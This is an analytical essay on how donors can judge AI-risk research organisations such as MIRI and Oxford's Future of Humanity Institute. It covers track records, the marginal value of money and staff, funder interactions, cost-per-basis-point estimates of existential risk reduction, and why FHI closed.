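The institute conceded more about its management than about its ideas. Muehlhauser said he had agreed with many of the criticisms of its past competence before Karnofsky published them. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could.

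Muehlhauser's list of improvements included a strategic plan and a donor database. The institute had also consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. Yudkowsky thought the improvements would have been impossible without more money, but Muehlhauser pointed out that many of them cost very little and said several came directly from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit.

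One reader worried that if the institute had ignored easily available advice about running a charity, it might also disagree with mainstream AI researchers because it had ignored the basics. Another reader, who had watched Wikimedia charities and a music association take years to become professionally run, thought the institute was quite normal. If most young charities make these mistakes, then making them is weak evidence about the quality of an organisation's research. Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of the new leaders, but they had been there so briefly that he preferred to judge the institute by its record.

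### Why a broader mission calls for a better team

Karnofsky's critics answered some of his objections by saying that the institute was trying to do more than he had assumed. He responded by separating three possible missions:

- **M1:** assemble a team to build a Friendly AI.
- **M2:** develop a theory of how to make AI safe, which another team could use in its own system.
- **M3:** reduce the risks from advanced AI by whatever means work, possibly including M1 and M2.

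He accepted that his objections had less force against M3, but argued that a broader mission requires the organisation and its team to meet a higher standard. Under M2, a donor can compare the institute with its rivals and check its results. Under M3, the institute might write papers one year and run conferences the next, so the donor is mostly paying for the staff's judgement about what to do.

The main achievements Muehlhauser offered as evidence of that judgement were the Sequences; Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists; and the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough.

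One commenter then asked Karnofsky what kind of organisation would be impressive enough for M3, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. This is a good challenge, because a standard that nobody can meet doesn't help a donor choose. Karnofsky's argument shows that a donor needs more evidence about the team when the mission is broad, but not that a narrow mission is worth more. An organisation committed to one theory has nothing left to offer if the theory fails, while one with a broad mission can move on to something else.

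The institute, now called MIRI, has in practice moved from something like M2 to M3, and still asks donors for the kind of trust that worried Karnofsky. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that it does not publish complete lists of its outputs and spending because it wants to stay free to try several strange projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively (MIRI, 2025). That may be the right way to run it, but outsiders have little to judge it by except their opinion of the staff.

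### How the institute fared afterwards

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and then concentrated on highly theoretical research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then directed, tried to judge that research directly instead of relying on indirect signs. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results, with some preference for work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

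The advisers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In total, it was about what the funder would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The advisers also thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was true, their verdict was weak evidence, but a group with poor results would also have reason to make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative and admitted that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work.

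Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year that would have let it expand as fast as it could. It made the grant partly because MIRI brought technically able people into a neglected field and had written in depth about the value alignment problem (how to give an advanced AI goals that match human values) as early as 2001. It also recognised that the review of MIRI's research might be wrong. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, and might do so again. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant for a year. After two years it would look for a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

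Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed its work on "logical induction" very positively. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. No outside academic had reviewed this work in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a more robust case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable. The review was much better evidence than the names MIRI had offered in 2011, because it came from an expert who had examined a particular piece of work.

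Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended another grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) recommended a further $7,703,750, which a committee set by combining its members' judgements. The four grants provided about $14.6 million in general support.

By the end of 2020, however, MIRI had decided that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to its 2024 strategy update. The 2016 reviewers had read a different line of work, so this doesn't settle whether they were right. MIRI scaled back its research ambitions while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022. It now thinks research on controlling advanced AI is very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction (MIRI 2024).

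Since then, MIRI has turned to raising the alarm about the race to build superintelligent AI, as it explained to donors (MIRI, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep access to current, safe applications. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) reported that the team had six new papers at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

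A fundraiser and two large gifts have also roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The fundraiser, its first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million, plus matching funds, towards a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. By comparison, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to budget around $8 million for 2026. The money shows that some donors have great confidence in MIRI, but not that it lowers the risk.

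### Which tests predicted well?

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate. The fuller version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives his reasons. In 2012 he took the lack of expert support as a sign that strong counterarguments existed. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them.

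Bostrom then published his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it because its message was very similar to MIRI's, but it got a good deal of positive attention. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

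| Test | Finding in 2012 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of argument | Unclear, with no answer to his main objections | Bostrom put similar arguments more clearly and people took them seriously |
| Endorsements | Few, and unspecific | Most experts turned out not to have engaged; one strongly praised a specific result in 2017 |
| Feedback loops | Weak | Reviewers struggled to assess the research, and MIRI judged its 2017 push largely a failure |
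| Confidence in its own judgement | Poorly grounded | Karnofsky came to credit the wider community with early insight about AI risk |
| Fit of goals and activities | Poor | Technical research became the main activity in 2013 |
| Financial control | A large theft | By 2016 Karnofsky thought operations had improved |

The tests were best at predicting how the research would go. Karnofsky's concern about feedback loops looks particularly well founded, because it is hard to improve research when even specialists can't tell whether it is working. MIRI's defenders could fairly reply that MIRI noticed its own failure within about three years and said so publicly, which many research groups don't do.

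The tests were least reliable on whether the institute had noticed something important. The reception of Bostrom's book suggests that the clarity test was right about the presentation but not the substance. Karnofsky had thought in 2007 that the subject deserved more serious attention, but he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas and relied on the lack of endorsements instead. In 2016 he said he would be more willing to investigate strange but important-sounding ideas, and less inclined to treat missing endorsements as evidence that an argument is wrong.

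Karnofsky also softened his view of feedback loops. His team had reviewed 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised at how many seemed to have involved little of this kind of feedback. He cited Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA too, which had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He still thought feedback was powerful and that much of the effective altruism community, people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, gave it too little weight. Historians write about Bell Labs and not about the laboratories that achieved nothing, so these examples are weaker evidence than they look. Karnofsky considered this objection and doubted that it explained everything he had seen.

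The management tests are the hardest to assess. MIRI fixed some of the problems Karnofsky had described, perhaps partly because of his warning. The theft mattered despite these improvements.

One case can't settle which tests a donor should use. MIRI did badly on all six, so its history can't show whether organisations that do well on them succeed. Nobody has observed how much MIRI has changed the risk, or in which direction, so Karnofsky's later opinion and his foundation's grants are also judgements made without knowing its results.

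### What grantmakers look for now

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which funds AI safety work, publishes its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. It prefers applicants with a clear theory of change and a record of valuable work, and considers what extra money would achieve. It will fund projects that will probably fail, provided success would be valuable enough, and projects that grantmakers would learn from. It also considers effects on the whole field, including the danger of supporting people who might commit academic fraud. It tries to screen out projects that could do serious harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress.

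Two of the fund's criteria are close to Karnofsky's. Asking for a theory of change is much like his test of whether activities fit goals, and an applicant's record is the closest match to the impressive achievements he wanted. The fund's list does not include endorsements, feedback loops or financial control, although other reviewers check approved applications for problems such as non-compliance with charity law. The larger difference is that the fund accepts a high chance of failure and looks separately for possible harm, since a very capable organisation can still make things worse. Karnofsky's six tests mostly assessed whether the institute could succeed.

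One grantmaker writes an assessment of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others can then read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the application if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. This may not suit the long shots that the fund wants to support. If the threshold is 2.5, a project that everybody scores at +3 gets funded, while one that scores +5, +5 and −3 averages 2.33 and does not. The low score might be a warning of harm, or it might come from the only grantmaker who didn't understand the idea. The average is the same either way, so the grantmakers have to talk to each other to find out which it is.

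The fund's example of a successful gamble is supporting Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Its team first supported him through another fund when other funders doubted the value of such videos, partly to find out whether they would work. The fund considers this one of its better grants and says the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people. Their effect on the risk is harder to observe than the number of viewers.

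### Does track record shut out new bodies?

A track record is fair evidence of competence even though new organisations can't have a long one, because having no record is different from having a bad one. The Singularity Institute was twelve years old in 2012, so Karnofsky could infer much more from its shortage of achievements than he could have from the same shortage in a group's first year. To judge a new organisation, a donor has to start from how well similar new organisations usually do and adjust for what its founders have done elsewhere.

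That starting point should probably be lower than it feels. Karnofsky warned that people tend to imagine the organisations whose accomplishments they already know about, which are mostly the effective ones. Too much emphasis on experience, though, would have ruled out Muehlhauser, who had never managed anything before he took over the institute and improved it. The ARM Fund says it is very open to people with no experience in AI safety if there are other signs that they may do great work. But if those signs are a famous university and a reference from someone the grantmakers know, the fund will mostly support newcomers who are well connected.

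A track record matters less to the choice if the donor can start small and learn. Suppose an established institute reliably produces 1.2 units of good a year. A new body has a 20 per cent chance of producing 3 units a year and an 80 per cent chance of producing 0.5, which averages 1.0. A donor who must commit to one of them for five years should choose the institute and expect 6 units. If the donor can instead fund the new body for a year, find out which kind it is, and switch to the institute if it is the worse kind, they can expect 1.0 + 4 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.2) = 7.24 units.

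If the funder learns nothing about the new body in the first year, the new body's advantage disappears, because five years of support for it would produce only 5 units on average. Trial grants to new bodies are therefore most worthwhile when their early work is easy to judge. A group that surveys laboratory accidents can show within a year whether it has collected usable data. A group developing a new theory of machine reasoning may need much longer, and the funder may still struggle to find anyone qualified to judge the theory, as Open Philanthropy found with MIRI.

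## How can two organisations be compared on what extra money or staff would achieve?

In 2011, the two obvious candidates for a donor worried about AI were the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Sotala (2011) tried to work out which would make better use of his donations by counting what each had produced over three years. He wanted concrete results, so he ignored successful fundraising and new hires. FHI had published a report on its achievements, but he had to piece together SIAI's mostly from its blog.

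| 2008 to 2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, plus 34 book chapters | 15 |
| Citations | 59 for the 22 articles | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Events | 3 | Yearly Singularity Summits and several others |
| Income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

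Sotala found it hard to say which organisation deserved his money. He thought FHI's achievements were much more impressive overall, which suggested it might be the better choice, but it was less focused on AI.

He also recognised that an organisation with three times the money should achieve three times as much. The figure for FHI's income is a rough estimate. A reader added up £231,000 of gifts in an annual report and doubled the total, reasoning that gifts made up about half the budget. But income can't explain much of the difference in citations. If the Singularity Institute's money arrived evenly through each year, it had about $580,000 over the same twelve months, so FHI had 1.2 times the income and 59 times the citations. FHI didn't have many more people either. The Singularity Institute paid three salaries in both 2008 and 2009, and FHI had only two researchers at work for half of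 the period its own report covered.

### What the counts missed

One paper on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other ways to improve human thinking, received 39 of FHI's 59 citations. A draft of it had been online since 2006. The next most cited article, with five citations, was much closer to existential risk because it covered how to estimate the probability of very unlikely disasters. Two of FHI's three events were also about cognitive enhancement, and one reader pointed out that a former FHI researcher wrote papers on John Locke's philosophy of mind. A donor who only wants to prevent extinction should give most of this work little weight.

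Citations also undercount the Singularity Institute's work. In these years, Yudkowsky wrote much of the Sequences, which total about a million words. Sotala thought the Sequences might have had more impact than all of both institutes' articles combined, but couldn't see how to measure it.

Sempere (2021) tried to measure this kind of writing in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, a review of twelve organisations that aim to improve the long-run future. One was Less Wrong, the discussion site founded in 2009 for which both institutes claimed credit. He guessed that 100 votes for posts there represented two weeks of research. Readers cast about 40,000 votes in 2020, which would represent roughly 17 years of research from a site with about six full-time staff. But people might have written many of the posts anyway and published them elsewhere. If that is true of two-thirds of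 them, the site was responsible for less than six years of research, about as much as its staff could have done themselves.

Even a perfect measure of the Singularity Institute's past influence would have been of limited use in 2011, because the institute had changed so much. Yudkowsky had stopped writing the Sequences. Ben Goertzel, who had organised two of its conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human), had left. A new donation could not fund more of the Sequences or more conferences organised by Goertzel.

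Another reader of the comparison gave an example of how two organisations can achieve the same amount per dollar on average but differ in what they would achieve with an extra dollar. Each has $500,000 and makes the same visible progress, but one has to spend $250,000 on fundraising. That organisation achieves as much with $250,000 of actual work as the other does with $500,000. An unsolicited donation should therefore do twice as much there, as long as returns don't diminish.

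### The price of one more good researcher

According to Carl Shulman, a two-year research post at FHI cost about $200,000, including office space and travel. He also said that for every two or three people it hired, FHI got about one researcher as good as Toby Ord or Anders Sandberg, a member of its core staff. Two years' work from an outstanding researcher therefore cost about $400,000 to $600,000.

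This assumes that the other hires contribute nothing, which is probably too pessimistic. It also counts the whole cost of the search against the first two years. If the good researcher stays for six years and the others leave after two, the total is $800,000 to $1 million, which lowers the cost of a year's work from $200,000–$300,000 to about $133,000–$167,000.

The success rate is also uncertain, because FHI had hired so few people. If, for example, two of its last four hires were outstanding and we started with no opinion about the true rate, that rate could easily be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. An outstanding researcher could then cost anywhere from $250,000 to over $1 million.

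A donor using FHI's average cost would have reached a similar answer, but only by luck. Its $711,000 paid for two or three full-time researchers, or about $240,000 to $360,000 each per year. A new post cost only $100,000 a year, but a new hire was less likely to be outstanding than the people already there. These differences roughly cancelled out, which a donor can't count on elsewhere.

Extra money could also free up the time of people who had already proved themselves. In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow there, answered a prospective donor's questions. He said that extra money would let FHI hire more people and give its staff longer contracts. It would also let staff spend less time applying for grants and meeting their requirements, which he thought would probably lead to more work on AI risk. If Armstrong was right,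 FHI produced off-topic papers partly because it lacked the kind of money a private donor could offer, so those papers were a weaker reason to give elsewhere than they had seemed.

For example, suppose a researcher known to be outstanding spends one day a week applying for a grant of $100,000 a year, and two more days on the off-topic work it pays for. A gift of the same amount would free those three days for work on existential risk. The money could instead pay a new hire for five days a week, but if the chance that the new hire is outstanding is between one-third and one-half, the expected value is only 1.7 to 2.5 days of an outstanding researcher's time. Freeing the existing researcher is therefore the better use of the money, until there are no more grants to replace.

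The effect of extra money or staff also changes as an organisation grows. By late 2012 FHI had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before. One person in the 2012 discussion thought FHI could use small extra sums much better than in previous years, when a shortage of suitable staff had held it back more. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI included £1 million to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and the rest was for junior staff. Reserves can be valuable, but a donor still using Shulman's figures would have expected that £1 million to pay for researchers.

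To finish the comparison, the donor needed an equivalent figure for the Singularity Institute. Someone who worked there said in 2012 that it was always looking for ways to free up Yudkowsky's time, and that this would be very hard to beat as a way to buy lower risk. Armstrong's colleagues could make the same argument about him. But the person gave no price for freeing up Yudkowsky's time, so the donor would have had to judge whether $500,000 at the Singularity Institute could achieve as much as employing another researcher like Sandberg for two years.

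### How other donors react

These calculations assume that the organisation ends up with the whole of the extra gift. That depends on what other donors do.

Suppose a foundation has decided to bring an institute's budget up to $1 million. Small donors have given $300,000, so the foundation plans to pay the other $700,000. If you now give $100,000, the foundation pays only $600,000 and the institute still has $1 million, so your counterfactual share is zero. But the foundation has an extra $100,000 to spend, so in effect you have paid for whatever it funds next.

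A different foundation might refuse to provide more than half of any organisation's budget. It would then match the $300,000, and your $100,000 would let it give another $100,000. Your counterfactual share would be 200 per cent, although some other organisation would lose the foundation's money. In 2021, Sempere suspected that Open Philanthropy was similarly reluctant to give too much to any single organisation. FHI didn't seem short of money to him, but he thought it might still be a good choice for donors who considered it important to accommodate that reluctance.

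Let *a* be what a dollar achieves at the institute and *b* what it achieves at the foundation's next choice. If each dollar you give the institute changes the foundation's contribution to it by *r* dollars, your dollar achieves *a*(1 + *r*) − *br*. In the table, *a* is 1.

| How the foundation reacts to each dollar | *r* | Value if *b* = 0.6 | Value if *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a dollar | −1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
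| Withdraws 50 cents | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adds a dollar | +1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The last column shows that if the foundation's next choice is better than the institute, a gift to the institute achieves more when the foundation withdraws than when it matches the gift. Donors often worry about withdrawal and hope for matching, but those who trust the foundation's judgement have less reason to worry about displacing its money.

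Large funders react to each other too. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, describes two funders who both think project A is best. The first prefers B next, and the second prefers C. If the first funder waits, the second pays for A, and the first can spend its money on B. (Sempere has it paying for C, which must be a slip.) But the second funder has the same reason to wait, and if both do, nobody funds the project they agree is best. Funders can also go wrong by deferring to each other, if each assumes the other knows of some problem with the project.

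The same reasoning applies to people who offer their work. FHI chose one of its research fellows from more than 170 applicants. If the successful candidate would write ten useful papers and the runner-up nine, taking the job adds only one paper at FHI. The runner-up then does something else, which may also be useful, just as the foundation's money is.

### What does it cost to reduce the risk?

A donor choosing between FHI and a group that works on feeding people after a nuclear war needs a common unit, because counting outstanding researchers doesn't help with that choice. The usual unit is 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, or one basis point.

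In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%...* (2021), Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked other people interested in effective altruism what they would pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. He was comfortable with $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was robust, and leaned towards $300 million if the opportunity couldn't wait. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work yet, but would pay for research into it. He based these figures partly on a project, which he declined to name, that people had recently come to consider worth funding.

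In September 2022 Zhang added a note that his figures were "very not robust" and that he was worried about other people relying on them. The charity evaluator SoGive then collected his and other people's answers in *What does good look like for longtermism*. It quoted his warning, but tentatively proposed the median answer, $1 billion (about £750 million), as its standard for a good longtermist charity. The median is not much more reliable than a single answer if the respondents had read each other's answers.

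The answers also measured different things. One person multiplied the 700,000 people now alive who would be saved, in expectation, by the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through a good health charity, and got $3.5 billion. This is what the reduction is worth by the standards of a health charity, but not necessarily what a donor should pay for it. Sempere explains the difference with headphones that he values at $6,000 or more but can buy for less than $500. A donor choosing between organisations that reduce existential risk wants the lowest price, and an estimate of the reduction's value doesn't help to find it.

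The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* is about value in this sense. American regulators usually value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Stanford GSB (2026) compares this with annual output of around $86,000 per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, Jones finds that spending 5 per cent of national output a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. At $10 million per life, Americans alone should be willing to pay about $340 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. This is a good argument for a large government programme, but not for choosing one recipient over another.

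Sempere's essay, written for SoGive some years before he posted it in July 2026, instead tries to estimate how much funders should pay to reduce existential risk. His ambitious threshold assumes the field spends all its money, $3 billion to $15 billion, to eliminate a total risk of 7 to 30 per cent. That is about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points, and he thinks funders should eagerly support anything cheaper. For his upper limit, he imagines humanity employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to eliminate a certain catastrophe. That would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points, and he would refuse to fund anything more expensive.

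His third threshold is the cost of technical AI safety research. He divided the field's total cost so far by the risk it had removed, which he guessed was between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. The result was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points. SoGive thought several of his inputs might be wrong, including the size of the field and how much risk it had removed. The calculation also leaves out any harm the field has done, and gives an average cost rather than a marginal one.

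| Estimate | Dollars per 0.01 points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, ambitious threshold | $5.4 million | A price to accept eagerly |
| Sempere, AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Average cost of past work |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Where he moves from funding to doubt |
| Sempere, upper limit | $3 billion | A price to refuse |
| Lives of people now alive, at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion | Value of the reduction |
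| Jones, applied to the United States | About $340 billion | Value of the reduction |

Even if we ignore the last two rows, the estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A newer paper, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), falls somewhere in the middle. It values a year of work by one more early-career researcher as much as a few million dollars donated to good health charities, using inputs its author considers very conservative. If we take this as $3 million, it is equivalent to saving 600 lives, or a 600 in 8 billion chance of saving everyone alive. If the researcher costs $150,000 a year, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $200 million. The author warns that the results are very sensitive to some unknown inputs, so I would not read much into the agreement with Zhang.

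Averaging these prices can also mislead donors. In Sempere's model of AI safety research, the median price is $27 million but the mean is $94 billion, because in some simulated cases the field has removed almost no risk and the price is enormous. Suppose one organisation is equally likely to need $10 million or $1 billion to reduce risk by one unit (0.01 points), while a rival is certain to need $100 million. Giving $1 million to the first buys either 0.1 or 0.001 units, an average of about 0.05, while giving it to the rival buys 0.01. The first is therefore about five times as good in expectation, yet its average price of $505 million makes it look five times worse. Donors should instead average the risk reduction per dollar, which for Sempere's AI research gives one unit for about $7 million. The optimistic case strongly affects this average, so it needs the most careful checking.

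The unit is also ambiguous, because a reduction of 0.01 percentage points could apply to the risk this century or to the risk that humanity ever dies out early. Two organisations could therefore quote the same cost for a 0.01-point reduction and mean very different things. SoGive's post shows how large the difference is, using a calculation by the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity could last another 8,000 centuries and the risk is the same in each, a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving them all requires a risk of about 0.115 per cent per century, since 0.99885⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001. If every century currently carries a risk of one in six, which is Ord's estimate for this century, reducing the long-run risk by 0.01 points would mean cutting the risk in every century by more than 16 percentage points.

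### What can still be ranked

Sempere's 2021 evaluations did not produce a ranking like GiveWell's, only far more uncertain, as he had hoped. He found FHI too large to assess in a short time, so he relied on its reputation, which he recognised might lag behind its actual work. He also warned readers against using the results for real decisions, having found significant errors in two of his earlier evaluations.

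Sempere's review of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) shows how much a comparison can depend on whose estimates are used. ALLFED researches foods that people could produce if a nuclear war blocked out the sun. A model it used gave 95 per cent confidence that extra money would do more there than in AI safety. Sempere put his own estimates into a model of the same question and got about 50 per cent. He still thought the case for having some organisation in this area was fairly solid, but he had heard doubts about the quality of ALLFED's work and couldn't find out its budget or how many staff it had.

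Organisations can sometimes be ranked despite uncertainty this large. In one of Sempere's notes, organisation A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good per unit of resources, and organisation B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap a great deal, but A is clearly the better bet. If we treat them as independent 90 per cent ranges on a logarithmic scale, A has about an 85 per cent chance of doing more good per unit of resources than B.

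Ranking two organisations is easier still when the greatest uncertainty is the same for both. Suppose one training programme turns $1 million into ten new AI safety researchers and another turns it into six. Nobody knows how much one more researcher lowers the risk, but that unknown multiplies both results, so it cancels out. The first programme is better unless the second's graduates are at least 1.67 times as useful on average, and a donor can get some idea of that by reading their work. Sempere suggests comparing people just above and just below the bar for admission to such a programme, which would also show how much it contributed to their later success. More generally, he recommends estimating intermediate results like these, adjusted for quality.

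The same approach partly answers Sotala's question. FHI was clearly ahead of the Singularity Institute as a source of academic research on existential risk, even without the paper on cognitive enhancement. The Singularity Institute may well have been better at getting new people interested. A donor who preferred one of these results to the other could have chosen on the evidence available in 2011, but a donor with no preference would have needed to know how many new people were worth one paper.

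Donors still have little published help. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public estimates of how much AI safety charities reduce the risk. Michael Dickens replied that no evaluator did this and that he knew only of Sempere's 2021 models. He thought people would disagree widely about the inputs, and that changing them would radically change the results, but he still wanted more people to try. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that estimates go out of date quickly. For instance, an organisation that works with one political party might become much less effective after an election.

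Some obstacles have more to do with incentives. A member of the funding platform Manifund pointed out in the same discussion that AI safety is a small field, where publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin, and that large funders gain little by publishing their analyses. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but its advice is for donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety organisations every year until 2021, explained in answer to Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) that the comparisons had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

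By April 2026 Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. They are easier to compare because they all produce the same kind of thing. For wider comparisons, Neel Nanda suggested in Trazzi's discussion that an evaluator should state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. An ALLFED supporter and an AI safety researcher would still disagree about which to accept, but each could see which organisations were best under their own assumptions.

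## When is an established research institute the best choice?

Donors who can't tell what each organisation would do with their money may prefer an established one. When a reader of *New x-risk organizations* asked in 2012 which organisation to support, another guessed that the Singularity Institute and FHI would reduce the risk most, because the others either did not exist yet or had little track record. The guess was reasonable, but FHI closed twelve years later with much of its largest grant unspent, mainly because its faculty at Oxford could not or would not let it hire.

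### What an institute offers and what it charges

An established institute has staff who know the subject, experienced managers, and published work that a donor can read. One inside a university also benefits from the university's name. In the discussion of *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, someone who worked for the Singularity Institute thought belonging to Oxford brought FHI credibility and money, while independence left their own institute freer to try strange things.

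Governments listened to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, names eight researchers whom the British parliament had invited to present their work. In 2021 the prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, at the United Nations. It is hard to know how much of this attention FHI owed to Oxford's name. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and Sandberg says it has had great success since. A group can apparently keep its credibility after leaving a university, although this one had first spent four years building it at Oxford.

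An institute can also keep people through gaps in funding. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), FHI's manager said that such gaps were common and that FHI had recently run down its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants. An organisation without reserves would have lost those researchers.

FHI's records were easier to check than most, though not complete. It put all its papers online, but its institutional funders had asked it not to post its progress reports, so people had to request them. It couldn't disclose much of its work with policymakers.

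The direct charge for belonging to Oxford was modest. A year of one researcher's work cost about £55,000 for salary, pension, rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of the administration. Of this, £8,000 was a university infrastructure charge. Research councils had to pay considerably more, but FHI could usually get the extra waived for posts funded by philanthropists. A small nuisance was that one American apparently had to donate through a separate organisation and ask it to pass the money on, so he left his donation plans unchanged. The larger drawbacks of membership were lost time and less freedom to hire.

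### From a three-year project to forty staff

FHI began in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given Oxford more than £70 million. The Oxford school named after him supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funding until 2016. Academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and Sandberg admits that FHI had none of these. So Oxford's first contribution was to attract a donor who would pay for research that the usual funders would have turned down.

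| Period | Money | Staff | Main limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | Martin's gift and a European Union project | Director and three paid researchers | Money |
| 2013–14 | About £700,000 a year | 12 | Short grants tied to particular projects |
| 2018–19 | A new £13.3 million grant | About 40 at the peak | Desks, and the faculty's capacity to process hires |
| 2020–24 | Much of that grant unspent | Back to the 2017 level by June 2022 | A freeze on hiring and fundraising |

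The stability of an established institute helped most with slow work. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. Few donors would have funded a new organisation to do five years of work like this.

After the book's success, FHI received much more money, on looser terms. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had received. FHI started a biosafety team, doctoral scholarships and a programme that gave young researchers two years to explore.

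Every appointment at FHI had to go through the faculty. Sandberg says senior people from other disciplines were nearly impossible to hire, which is a serious handicap for an institute that studies pandemics and AI. The university also made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg thought this let it take chances on unusual people. It also means that the trained staff a donor might have admired were mostly a small permanent core.

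Accepting money was slow as well. It once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The journalist Tom Ough describes a more serious case in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it worldwide to warn of a second. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

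### Why did Oxford close it?

The freeze began in 2020, although the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) sometimes negotiated exceptions. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation".

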